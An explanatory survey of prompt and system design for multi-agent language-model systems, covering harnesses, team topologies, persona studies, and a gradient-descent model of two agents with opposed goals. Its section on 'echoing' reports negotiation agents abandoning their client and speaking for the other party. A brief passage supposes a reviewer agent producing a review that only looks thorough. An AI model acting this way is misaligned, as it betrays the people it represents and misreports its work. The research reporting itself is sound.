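# Prompt and System Design for Multi-Agent Language-Model Systems: Theory and Evidence

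## Agents, prompts, messages and what a designer can set

A multi-agent language-model system is a group of language models that exchange text to carry out a task. The group may write software together, negotiate a price on behalf of two companies, or check each other's answers. Designers usually leave the models unchanged and instead write each one's instructions, decide whose messages it receives, and choose a rule for combining several outputs into one result. These choices change what the group does, sometimes in ways the designers did not intend. Researchers have tried to predict these changes with mathematical models, some borrowed from economics and game theory, and to measure them in experiments.

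### One agent, one turn

A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with its own instructions, its own context and usually some tools, such as a command line or web search. The context is all the text the model can read when it produces its next output. The harness is the software that runs the agents, delivers their messages and executes their tool calls. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and harness together, as the AI developer Anthropic notes in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

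Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes one turn of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file. The harness assembles the context from standing instructions, a description of each tool, a note on which folders the agent may change, the working directory, and finally the user's request. Software converts the context into tokens, the pieces of text (often a word or part of one) that a model reads and writes. The model's reply contains either a closing message or a request for a tool call, for instance to print the README. If the reply requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the context and calls the model again. This can happen hundreds of times in one turn. The turn ends when the model replies with a closing message instead.

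In a team, the harness can copy that closing message into another agent's context, where it becomes more text to read.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop as a formula. If *h*ₜ is the agent's history at step *t*, *α*ₜ the action it takes and *o*ₜ what comes back, then

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ⊕ (*α*ₜ, *o*ₜ),

where ⊕ means "append". The history grows until it reaches the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can handle in one call. Codex deals with this by replacing the history with a shorter version. So an agent's working memory is whatever the harness puts in front of the model, and a colleague's warning from an hour ago may have dropped out of it.

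### What a designer can set

In an invented example, a developer at an online shop has changed the login code so that customers stay signed in for thirty days instead of one. Three agents review the change before it goes live. The designer of this team can set the following without retraining any model.

| Setting | What it fixes | In the review |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The standing instructions an agent receives before any task or message. The role prompt is the part that tells it who it is and what it is responsible for. | Security: "Look for ways an attacker could exploit this change." Tests: "Name any behaviour in this change that no test covers." Speed: "Estimate what this change costs on a busy day." |
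| Stated goal | The outcome the prompt asks for | "Keep faulty login code off the live site." |
| Information | Which documents and history each agent receives | All three get the change and the existing tests |
| Topology | Who can send messages to whom | Each reviewer reports to the harness; no links between reviewers |
| Communication protocol | When agents may send messages, and in what format | One report each, with four fields: verdict, finding, evidence, confidence |
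| Combination rule | How several outputs become one | A single "block" stops the change |
| Stopping rule | When the work ends | After three reports |

A report from the security reviewer might read: *verdict:* block; *finding:* a stolen login stays valid after the customer changes her password; *evidence:* session file, line 88; *confidence:* high. The designer could also let the agents write free prose. *MAS-PromptBench* (Bai and Shi, 2026) compares three degrees of formality: unrestricted sentences, labelled slots that agents fill in their own words, and a machine-readable form in which some slots accept only a fixed set of values. In all three, the receiving agent knows only what the sender wrote down, so anything the security reviewer noticed but left out of its report does not reach the other agents.

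The combination rule can matter as much as any prompt. Suppose the security reviewer writes "block" and the other two write "approve". The change stops under the rule in the table, but it would go live under a majority vote with the same agents and reports.

An agent's objective, the outcome it pursues in practice, may differ from the goal stated in its prompt. For example, a reviewer agent told to keep faulty code off the site may instead produce whatever looks like a thorough review.

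### Five structures

Most teams are variations on a few topologies. Bai and Shi use five, and the login review fits each of them.

- **Single.** One agent receives all three sets of instructions and writes one verdict.
- **Independent.** The agents work in parallel and exchange nothing. A rule, in Bai and Shi's case a majority vote, combines their outputs. This is the arrangement in the table above.
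- **Sequential.** The agents form a chain, each receiving the output of the one before, with no messages going back.
- **Centralised.** A coordinator, here an agent that assigns work to the others, hands out the three reviews, collects the reports and writes the verdict. The reviewers do not communicate with one another.
- **Decentralised.** Every reviewer can message every other. They exchange reports, reconsider, and vote.

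The names are not quite standard, so two papers that report results for "independent" agents may have tested different things. Kim and colleagues have no sequential structure; their fifth is a "hybrid", with a coordinator and some direct links between workers. For their independent agents, the harness joins the outputs end to end instead of taking a vote.

The designer could replace the review's independent topology with a chain that runs from security to tests to speed, leaving every other setting as it is. The harness would still collect all three verdicts, and one "block" would still stop the change.

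| Agent | Text it reads when reviewers are independent | Text it reads in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Its prompt, the change, the existing tests | The same |
| Tests | Its prompt, the change, the existing tests | The same, plus the security report |
| Speed | Its prompt, the change, the existing tests | The same, plus the tests report |

The tests reviewer now has the sentence about stolen logins in its context and can look for a test of that case, although nobody edited a prompt. The speed reviewer has the sentence only if the tests reviewer repeated it. Mistakes spread the same way. If the security reviewer had wrongly written that a password change cancels every session, the tests reviewer might well have relied on that claim, and the three verdicts would no longer be independent reviews of the code. Which structure works better depends heavily on the task.

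Real harnesses have defaults for these choices, and a designer who does not know them can misjudge what information an agent has. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a lead agent can start a team of other agents. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each new teammate loads the project's instruction files and a prompt from the lead, but not the lead's conversation history. If the shop's developer had already told the lead that logins on shared computers were a known worry, the reviewers would not have that information unless the lead included it in their prompts. The harness also labels each teammate's message as coming from another Claude session, not the user, so a teammate cannot grant permission on the user's behalf.

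### Shared goals and separate ones

All three reviewers serve the same developer, and they can be given a single score based on how often their joint verdict was right. Bai and Shi's formal description of a team also uses a single score, between 0 and 1, which good prompts should maximize. The rest of the description consists of the agents, the workflow that links them and the protocol.

Suppose instead that an outside contractor wrote the login change and gets paid when the shop accepts it. The contractor's agent answers questions from the shop's reviewer. The topology and message format can stay the same, but the agent that reports "no known problems" now has instructions that favour acceptance. Each side has its own score for the outcome, so no single score captures a good one. Different people probably wrote the two prompts.

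Research on multi-agent systems, which began long before language models, considered this situation from the start. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) recount that in this tradition an intelligent agent reacts to its surroundings, takes initiative and is social, meaning that it can cooperate or compete, reason about what others want and negotiate with them. They argue that most language-model teams lack the social part. Developers train each model in isolation to answer users, and the cooperation comes from a script or an orchestrating program. This hardly matters for the three reviewers, since separate opinions and a sensible rule may be all the job needs, but it matters more for the shop and the contractor.

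### Why a team needs a single-agent baseline

If the login change is 4,000 tokens long, three reviewers read at least 12,000 tokens in total, and three models reason about it instead of one. The messages they exchange add more tokens. When *n* agents take up to *k* steps each and discuss for *d* rounds, Kim and colleagues count on the order of *dnk* model calls, compared with *k* for one agent. With three reviewers, ten steps and two rounds, that is about sixty calls, compared with ten for one agent. If the team finds more faults than one agent working once, the extra reading and reasoning might be the entire explanation. The fair comparison, or single-agent baseline, is one agent with the same task and a similar token budget.

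Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, ran this comparison on questions that require several facts in sequence. They gave one agent and five kinds of team the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model spends on intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered an average of 41.8 per cent of questions correctly across four models and two question sets, and the best team design answered 38.8 per cent. At 10,000 tokens the scores were nearly equal, at 42.6 per cent for the single agent and 42.3 per cent for the best team design. The teams did clearly better only at 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning.

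They also offer a reason. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context, and *M* the messages that agents write from it. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, gives

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The proof is intuitive. An agent that holds *C* could write the messages *M* itself and then decide just as the team would have, so with ideal use of its context it can do no worse.

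The inequality describes an ideal reader of *C*, but actual models lose track of information in long or messy text. When Tran and Kiela masked 70 per cent of the context, or replaced that share with random tokens, a sequential team overtook the single agent. The inequality also applies only if the single agent could have had all the information the team had, which is not the case when agents hold different private documents. The experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, on text alone, with no tools. Their results are a good reason to require a single-agent baseline, but a much weaker reason to avoid teams. Studies also match budgets differently. Kim and colleagues equalised the total number of reasoning steps, which is a looser match because one step can be far longer than another.

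### From the first frameworks to 2026

The field of multi-agent systems dates back to the 1980s, but teams of language models took shape in 2023 and 2024. CAMEL (2023) had two models work through a task by talking to each other in assigned roles, with little human input. Its developers saw the models swap roles, repeat instructions and get stuck in endless exchanges. MetaGPT and ChatDev gave agents the jobs of a software company. AutoGen supplied a general framework for conversations between agents. In multi-agent debate, which Yilun Du and colleagues proposed in 2023, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. People wrote the prompts for all of this work by hand, and Bai and Shi observe that the influential frameworks still rely on handwritten prompts.

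By March 2026, coding tools widely supported subagents (Willison, 2026), which are agents that another agent starts for a particular job. Code review is a common example. OpenAI's *Subagents* shows a Codex user asking for one agent per point (security, bugs, flaky tests and so on) and a summary once all have finished. It also defines a three-agent review team, in which one agent maps the relevant code, another looks for risks under the instruction "Review code like an owner", and the third checks documentation. By default, Codex keeps at most six agents open at once and does not let subagents start their own. According to OpenAI, users mostly ask for subagents explicitly, but project instructions can also call for them, and ChatGPT at its "Ultra" setting delegates suitable work without being asked.

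Claude Code offers both centralised and more decentralised arrangements. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a subagent works in its own context and returns only a summary, which keeps search results and logs out of the main conversation. Agent teams, which are experimental and off by default, add a shared task list and let teammates message one another directly. Anthropic suggests starting with three to five teammates and warns that teams use far more tokens than a single session. It recommends a single session or subagents for sequential work or several edits to one file. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes how the company's own agents share the daily upkeep of a codebase, from sorting feedback to reviewing changes, while people set the goals and review the output.

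## Role prompts and why agents abandon their roles

OpenAI's example of a code-review team includes an agent told to review "like an owner". A designer could write that line for several reasons, and role prompts work better for some of them than for others. A model may make fewer mistakes when its prompt describes it as an expert. Different roles may also divide the labour, so that three reviewers do not all look for the same bug. And a role can specify whose interests an agent serves when the agents work for different people, as with the shop and the contractor.

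### Expert roles and accuracy

Early large tests of personas (descriptions of who the model is supposed to be) were discouraging. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) added personas to system prompts and gave models from four families 2,410 factual questions. The personas did not improve accuracy over a prompt without one. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) tested 162 personas on seven models, using thirty rewordings of "a helpful assistant" as a control. Results varied more across the personas than across the rewordings. Personas therefore had effects, but designers could not rely on them to improve results.

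In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model given an expert persona in the right field should do no worse than one without a persona, and that irrelevant details such as a name should make no difference. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks. Depending on the model and the kind of expert, expert personas helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 per cent of the tasks. One exception was Gemma 2 27B, which as a narrow specialist did worse on 22 per cent of tasks and better on half as many. Irrelevant details did more harm. Giving a model a name or a favourite colour could lower its performance by almost 30 percentage points. That figure comes from the worst persona in a group, so a typical name presumably does less damage, but naming an agent for fun still adds a small risk with no benefit.

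In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) think the results conflict because of how models learn. A model learns facts in pretraining, when it is trained to predict text, and developers later train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In tests on six open models, personas tended to improve the behaviour learned in later training but reduce factual accuracy. A short expert persona lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, from 71.6 to 68.0 per cent, and a long one lowered it to 66.3. Without a persona, the small model Mistral-7B correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36. With a maths expert persona, it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3, when there is only one. A "safety monitor" persona, however, raised the share of attacks that models refused on one benchmark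 from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall, though this is a guess.

Expert roles bring a similar tradeoff in longer answers. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions and a second model grade the answers from 1 to 5. A well-matched expert role raised the score for depth of expertise from 3.64 to 3.92 but lowered the score for clarity from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy barely changed. The role helped slightly when people wanted advice but hurt when they wanted an explanation.

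The most recent test, which also covers the newest models, is *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It compared requests from real chat logs in which the user had assigned a role, such as cardiologist, with versions that left the role out. Both versions carried the same checkable constraints, for example a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. All eight models followed the constraints less often with a role. The drop was 17 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 20 for GPT-5.4, 29 for Gemini 3 Flash and 30 for Llama 3.3 70B. Depth of expertise rose by about 8 points in GPT-5.4 and by 18 to 20 in four Qwen models, but did not change in Claude Sonnet 4.6. Whether the role made answers more correct depended on which model graded them. Answers given with a role also contained more unsupported statistics and names, apparently because they were longer.

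Hu and colleagues reported that expert personas help with format, which seems to contradict this, but their scores came from a language-model judge that favoured well-organised answers. Ji and colleagues used a program that accepts or rejects each reply, which is closer to a harness that has to parse every message. They did find that compliance fell less for constraints on a reply's outer structure than for constraints on its content. In the login review, a grand title for the security agent would probably leave the four fields of its report intact but make it less likely to follow a rule such as "quote no customer data".

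All of these tests changed who the model was supposed to be and kept the task the same, so they aren't evidence against giving the agent something specific to do, such as "Look for ways an attacker could exploit this change".

### Making agents differ from one another

Ten copies of one model with the same prompt tend to do the same thing. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied whether roles can prevent this, using a game that identical players usually lose. Each of ten agents picks a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate and do not know how many agents are playing. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

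Suppose the target is 124. All ten agents start in the middle of the range, at 25, and the total of 250 is too high. If they all keep halving the range in the same way, they end up stuck between 12 (total 120, too low) and 13 (total 130, too high). They can win if six agents stay at 12 and four move to 13, but they have no way to discuss who should move.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended halving the range. The persona prompt added a character description before the same text, for instance Andrej, a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third prompt also included a persona and told the agent to think about what the others might guess and to complement them.

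To measure coordination, let *x*ᵢ,ₜ be agent *i*'s guess in round *t* minus an equal share of the target, and let *V*ₜ be the sum of these over all agents, which is the group's error. As before, *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another. One of Riedl's measures is

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σᵢ *I*(*x*ᵢ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁).

When *S* is positive, the group's error reveals more about the next error than the separate guesses do when one adds up their contributions. Riedl found positive values under all three prompts, so *S* alone does not distinguish a team from a crowd. A more telling measure is

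*I*₃ = *I*((*x*ᵢ,ₜ, *x*ⱼ,ₜ, *x*ₖ,ₜ); *V*ₜ₊₁),

the amount that three agents' guesses jointly reveal about the next error. After a correction for chance, it was near zero under the plain and persona prompts and clearly positive only when agents also had the instruction to think about the others. The coordination was of a simple kind, since a third agent's guess added almost nothing to what the best pair revealed. Stable differences between agents were more common with personas than without, and more common still with the added instruction.

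However, GPT-4.1's success rate did not differ significantly between the prompts. Riedl repeated the experiment on four other models, with 100 groups per prompt.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona, and think about the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

With 100 groups in each cell, chance could produce a gap of up to about 14 points between two mid-range rates, but the gains from personas in Gemini and Qwen3 are larger. The extra instruction brought no clear gain over personas in any model, even though it produced the best coordination scores in GPT-4.1. Qwen3's agents tended to reason in circles when the feedback seemed contradictory, so Riedl had to add a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering it.

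Neither the choice of personas in a group nor their variety made a detectable difference. Riedl concludes that the agents needed something to set them apart, and that almost anything would do. An agent told it is an engineer who likes classical music is no better at adding up to 124 than one told it is a cattle rancher, but the two guess differently. In real work, the differences have to match the parts of the job. A designer can create these differences through the agents' instructions, as in the login review, or by making one agent responsible for something, such as safety. The game also cannot show that a team is worth having, because a single agent could find the number by repeatedly halving the range.

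### Agents that change sides

In a negotiation, a role prompt has to keep an agent on its assigned side. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having customer agents negotiate with seller agents over hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies. Each agent had private instructions and tools. For example, a hotel customer agent was told to get a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150, and gained a point for every dollar below that. The hotel's agent gained points for completing the booking, profit and extras.

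Shekkizhar and colleagues use the term "echoing" for when an agent abandons its assigned role and speaks or decides as its partner would. In one conversation, a hotel's agent confirmed a room for a Mr Smith at $140. The customer agent, which had been booking on Mr Smith's behalf, then confirmed the room to him again and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" CAMEL's developers had encountered echoing in 2023, but nobody had measured it on the scale that Shekkizhar and colleagues did.

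They paired each of 22 versions of the customer agent (different models, some at several levels of reasoning effort) with each of three sellers, for 66 configurations, and collected over 2,500 conversations. GPT-4o read each completed conversation and judged whether an agent had taken on the other's role, and if so, which agent and in which message. Customers switched roles more often than sellers. The rates varied greatly by model, and for some models by what was on sale.

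| Customer's model | Echoing rate across the three markets | Average turn of the first echo |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | 3 to 4 |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 3 to 4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell in between, with rates that differed by about 43 percentage points from one market to another. Larger models were not always less prone to echoing, since the open models Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, at 11.5 and 9.1 per cent, had lower rates than many larger ones. Shekkizhar and colleagues also tested doctor–patient conversations, where echoing was rarer and appeared only in GPT-5 (2 per cent), the Gemini 2.5 models (15 to 18 per cent) and Llama 3.1 8B (30 per cent). In one of these conversations, the patient began to interpret its own blood-sugar readings for the doctor.

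The experiment also tested whether a firmer role prompt would help, using three versions. The minimal version just named the role: "You are a customer agent booking a hotel room." The behavioural version added that the agent should act like someone who needs a room and wants good value. The third, called identity boundary, also told the agent that it represented only the customer and was "not responsible for the hotel's business success, revenue, or occupancy goals". Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate stayed between 64 and 73 per cent with all three. Results for OpenAI's models were mixed, with modest improvements at best.

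Reasoning helped only a little. Models echoed in 37.7 per cent of conversations without reasoning, and in 32.7, 32.8 and 32.9 per cent at low, medium and high effort. This may be because their written reasoning covered the booking, the points and how to sound polite, but hardly ever which side the agent was on. A customer agent using o3 at high effort wrote the supplier's sales proposal, with a unit price, a delivery date and an offer to answer any questions.

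About 93 per cent of all conversations ended in a completed transaction, and the judge looked only at those. Every echo in the figures above therefore comes from a completed deal, and a company that tracked only whether deals closed would have noticed none of this. It is less clear how much money the echoing cost. The first echo came at turn 7.6 on average (the median was 8), and conversations with an echo lasted 9.6 turns on average, so many agents probably changed sides when the terms were nearly settled. Mr Smith had his $140 room before his agent switched to the hotel's side. In one car sale, the dealer wanted $36,000 for a car with a backup camera. The buyer, talking like a dealer, offered to "include" the camera at $35,000, and the real dealer agreed. The value of the deals varied widely within a single configuration, but that variation doesn't measure the effect of echoing. Even if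 echoing sometimes brings a discount, few people would want to be represented by an agent that may start working for the other party.

The exact rates also depend on which model judges the conversations. GPT-4o agreed with human reviewers on 91 per cent of 150 conversations, but on a further sample it found echoing in 28 per cent of conversations, while GPT-4.1 found it in 46 per cent. The ranking of models is probably more reliable than any single percentage.

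### Stating the role in every message

Changing the message format kept agents in their roles better than a firmer prompt did. Shekkizhar and colleagues required each reply to have two fields, a short description of the agent's role and the message itself, and the harness passed only the message to the partner. An agent had to write something like "customer's booking agent" each time it replied. This may work simply because it puts the role among the latest words in the agent's context.

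With this format, the echoing rate was 9 per cent across 24 configurations of GPT and Claude Sonnet models. The fair comparison is with the same models before the change, not with the 33 to 38 per cent in the reasoning comparison, because those averages include the Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest echoing rate, but the test excluded Gemini because it had trouble combining tools with a fixed reply format. Shekkizhar and colleagues call the reduction from the earlier GPT and Claude rate drastic, but GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 already echoed little, so the gain must have come mostly from models like GPT-4o. Whether the format would reduce echoing in Gemini 2.5 Flash is unknown.

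Reminding agents of their role every few turns did not work in the one form that Shekkizhar and colleagues tried, which appended the role instruction to the agent's own earlier message. Agents copied the reminder into their replies. For example, a customer agent that was already talking like a hotel clerk would end its reply by saying that it was a customer agent. A reminder in a separate system message might work better.

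The closest thing to a replication points to another part of the harness, the message labels. Chat models learn from transcripts that label each message as coming from the user or the assistant. When two models talk to each other, a harness may give both the same labelled transcript, so that one model's own words appear under its partner's label. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, compared this with a harness that relabels the history for each agent as "self" and "partner" without changing the words. They paired GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus in all nine combinations, with one model as a client who has a problem and the other as the person responding. Human annotators found echoing in 9 to 82 per cent of conversations with the shared transcript and in none with the relabelled one. An automatic judge had flagged 3 to 24 per cent of the relabelled conversations, all false alarms according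 to the annotators, so low rates based on a judge alone call for caution.

Every harness should relabel, since it takes no extra effort, but relabelling is unlikely to eliminate echoing. Shekkizhar and colleagues already kept a separate history for each agent and still saw echoing rates of up to 73 per cent in longer negotiations with tools and opposed interests. Current models may well echo less often than these rates suggest, because neither experiment included the frontier models of late 2026, and GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the earlier experiment, was also the least prone to echoing.

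### What causes it

Labels are the only cause that an experiment has isolated. Shekkizhar and colleagues favour training as the explanation. Developers train models to help people, so a model gets a lot of practice as the booking agent and very little as the customer. This would explain why customers echo more than sellers. Luo and Laban propose much the same explanation, but neither group retrained a model to test whether practice as a customer would help.

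Some related evidence comes from inside the models. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three open models answer the same 240 questions in 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and also as themselves. They recorded the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes, and took the difference between two averages:

*v* = *ā*(default assistant) − *ā*(all roles).

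The direction *v* is the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it shows how close the model is to its usual character. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the assistant's end, while ghosts and bards lie near the other end. Pushing the activations away from the assistant's end made models more willing to take on a role completely. Even without this intervention, models in conversations with simulated users drifted when a user was in emotional distress or pressed them about their own nature, though they stayed in place during coding and other practical tasks. Lu and colleagues limited the harm by capping the activations, pulling them back whenever they left the normal range along the axis. They conclude that training ties a model only loosely to its usual character.

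That kind of drift leads away from the assistant character, while an echoing customer seems to drift towards it. A hotel clerk might ask "Is there anything else I can assist you with today?", but the question is also a stock phrase of AI assistants. Perhaps many customer agents are falling back into the assistant character rather than copying the hotel clerk. If so, a cap that holds a model close to that character would make it a worse customer. Lu and colleagues did not study pairs of agents, so this remains speculation. Two neighbours haggling over a used car would make a useful test, since neither role resembles an assistant.

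Long contexts are the other main suspected cause. The role prompt stays the same length while the conversation grows, and echoing did become more likely in later turns. However, Shekkizhar and colleagues did not vary length by itself, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, which rarely echoed, did so early on. *ATC* (2026) reports a similar pattern in long conversations among agents with different jobs, such as planning and verification. The further an agent departed from its own role, the more its output resembled another agent's (a correlation of 0.76). Part of that correlation may come from the scoring, because a message that fits one role badly will often fit another better. *ATC*'s remedy is to score each output against the agent's role, have the agent rewrite it if it fails, and check it again before it enters the shared context, where other agents might build on it.

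A model can also lose its usual manner with no partner to copy. *ContextEcho* (2026) documents this in long coding sessions with models from ten organisations. Neither the model's family nor its level of reasoning predicted how far it would drift, and replacing the history with a shorter version did not reliably restore its usual manner. Inserting one exchange did, but that exchange also makes models more compliant, whether or not they have drifted. The comparison between models uses a single representative session, so it shows that a long context can be enough to cause drift but not how often that happens.

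## A mathematical model of two agents with different objectives

In the echoing experiments, problems arose when an agent dropped its own side's instructions. Two agents with different goals might instead both keep to their instructions while taking turns revising the same proposal. The proposal could then end at one side's target, end somewhere in between, or never settle. In *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), two of whom also worked on the echoing experiments, work out which of these happens in a simple mathematical model. Each agent improves the proposal by gradient descent, a method for reducing error in small steps, so the model builds on earlier work about whether a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, can carry out gradient descent on the contents of its prompt.

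### Gradient descent on examples in a prompt

Suppose the data are pairs of numbers (x, y), and the task is to find a number w so that wx comes close to y. This is a small regression problem. With N pairs, the loss measures how bad a guess w is:

L(w) = (1/2N) Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)².

The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current guess, (1/N) Σᵢ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. Gradient descent moves the guess against the slope:

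new w = w − η × gradient,

where η is the step size.

With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the right answer is w = 2. Starting from w = 0 with η = 0.2, the gradient is −5 and the guess moves to 1. The next steps take it to 1.5 and 1.75, so each step halves the remaining error. With η = 0.4, the guess would reach 2 in one step. With η above 0.8, each step would overshoot and leave a larger error than before.

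Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights, the numbers fixed in training. Researchers call this in-context learning. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed how a transformer could do this for regression. The relevant part is the attention layer, which computes a query for each token and compares it with a key from every other token. It then adds up the other tokens' values, emphasizing those whose keys match the query better.

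One step of gradient descent from w = 0 has the same form. After that step, the prediction for a new input x is

(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢx).

Here the new input is the query, the old inputs xᵢ are the keys, and the answers yᵢ are the values. For x = 3 in the example, the two matches are 3 and 6, so the weighted sum of the answers is 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Multiplying by η/N = 0.1 gives 3, the same prediction as with the guess w = 1.

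The correspondence is exact for linear self-attention, which omits the softmax, the step that turns the matches into positive weights that sum to one. Von Oswald and colleagues first wrote down suitable weights by hand. They then trained a single linear self-attention layer on random regression problems with ten examples each, and it made almost the same predictions as one gradient step. Networks with several layers matched several steps, and some learned to beat plain gradient descent by correcting for the loss being steeper in some directions than others.

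*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) later proved that a single linear layer can do no better on such problems than one gradient step. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) examined whether training would find such algorithms, and studied a form of gradient descent that rescales the step by different amounts in different directions.

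One step of gradient descent is often not enough. In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) studied a one-layer transformer that had to output the unknown weights themselves. With d weights and n examples, the best single step has size n/(n + d + 1). For the 10 weights and 20 examples used in their experiments, this step leaves on average about 35 per cent (11/31) of the initial squared error.

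Huang and colleagues then let the transformer write its new estimate into the context and read it again. This is a simple form of chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Each pass adds a gradient step. They proved that the number of passes needed for a near-exact answer grows only with the logarithm of d, and that training can find weights that achieve this. In their experiments, the error came close to zero with 10 passes and kept falling up to 40 passes. The transformer had trained on correct intermediate estimates, but it also worked when continuing from its own estimates.

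When the current estimate is text in the context, it can come from a different agent. Cosentino and colleagues use this to let two agents continue from each other's estimates.

### Whether language models really learn this way

Von Oswald and colleagues expected their linear layers to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) raised the main objection in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* The regression results show that some weights make a transformer perform gradient descent, but not that a model trained on ordinary text has such weights, because the transformers in those experiments were trained only on regression problems. At the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model, the hand-built query and key matrices would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros, while the model's actual matrices are far less sparse.

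Shen and colleagues also found that LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when the same eight examples appeared in a different order. Ordinary gradient descent averages over all the examples, so their order makes no difference. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, covers work on transformers in which each token can read only the tokens before it, as in most language models. In these transformers, the construction gives online gradient descent, which handles examples one at a time and depends on their order, so Shen and colleagues' result does not rule it out. This online version may also never reach the best answer, because its steps do not get smaller.

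Dai and colleagues (2023) made a bolder claim, that examples in a prompt change a language model's internal outputs much as fine-tuning on the same examples would. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* and found that a control network with random weights, which cannot learn in context, scored about as high as the trained model. The similarity was also low, averaging 0.10 across six data sets on a measure where 1 means that both changes point the same way. One reason is that fine-tuning adjusts early layers using information from later ones, whereas a model reading a prompt passes information only forwards. A version of gradient descent that followed this restriction scored 0.17. Deutch and colleagues do not treat their result as evidence against the regression papers, which are about fitting a small model inside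 the transformer's computation, not about changing the transformer's own weights.

The best reply so far is a mathematical identity. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved that context affects a transformer block exactly as a small change to the block's weights would:

T_W(C, x) = T_V(x), with V = W + ΔW.

T is the block's output, C is the context, x is the current token, W is a weight matrix, and ΔW is a simple change to W that depends on C and x. The identity holds for any prompt, even in an untrained network, so it is not evidence that a model has learned to learn. Dherin and colleagues wrote the changes from successive tokens as gradient steps, but they acknowledge that any series of additions can be written that way. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result but leaves models trained on language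 for future work.

In-context learning may have no single mechanism. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a set of random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before. When the set was small, the transformer memorised the processes and used the context to identify which one it was seeing; when the set was large, it looked up what had followed the current symbol earlier in the context. For sets of intermediate size, it started with the lookup method and later switched to memorising. *Context Collapse* (2026) also describes a rival account, in which a model infers its task from the examples by Bayesian updating.

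To apply to two agents revising a proposal, the model requires each agent to move the proposal part of the way towards its own target, and to move it further when the proposal is further from that target. How the agent does this matters less. This is a reasonable first guess about a haggling agent, and a designer could check it by comparing successive drafts. Cosentino and colleagues studied linear-attention transformers and, in some runs, GPT-5-mini with the gradient formula in its prompt. All of these agents solved regression problems, so the study did not check the assumption on open-ended work.

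### The two updates

To make the symbols concrete, suppose the shop and its outside contractor are settling a maintenance contract with two terms, monthly support hours and the length of the warranty. Each term runs on a scale from 0, which the contractor wants, to 1, which the shop wants. The contractor's agent, W, and the shop's agent, U, take turns, with W going first:

wₜ₊₁ = uₜ − ηS_W(uₜ − w*)

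uₜ₊₁ = wₜ₊₁ − ηS_U(wₜ₊₁ − u*)

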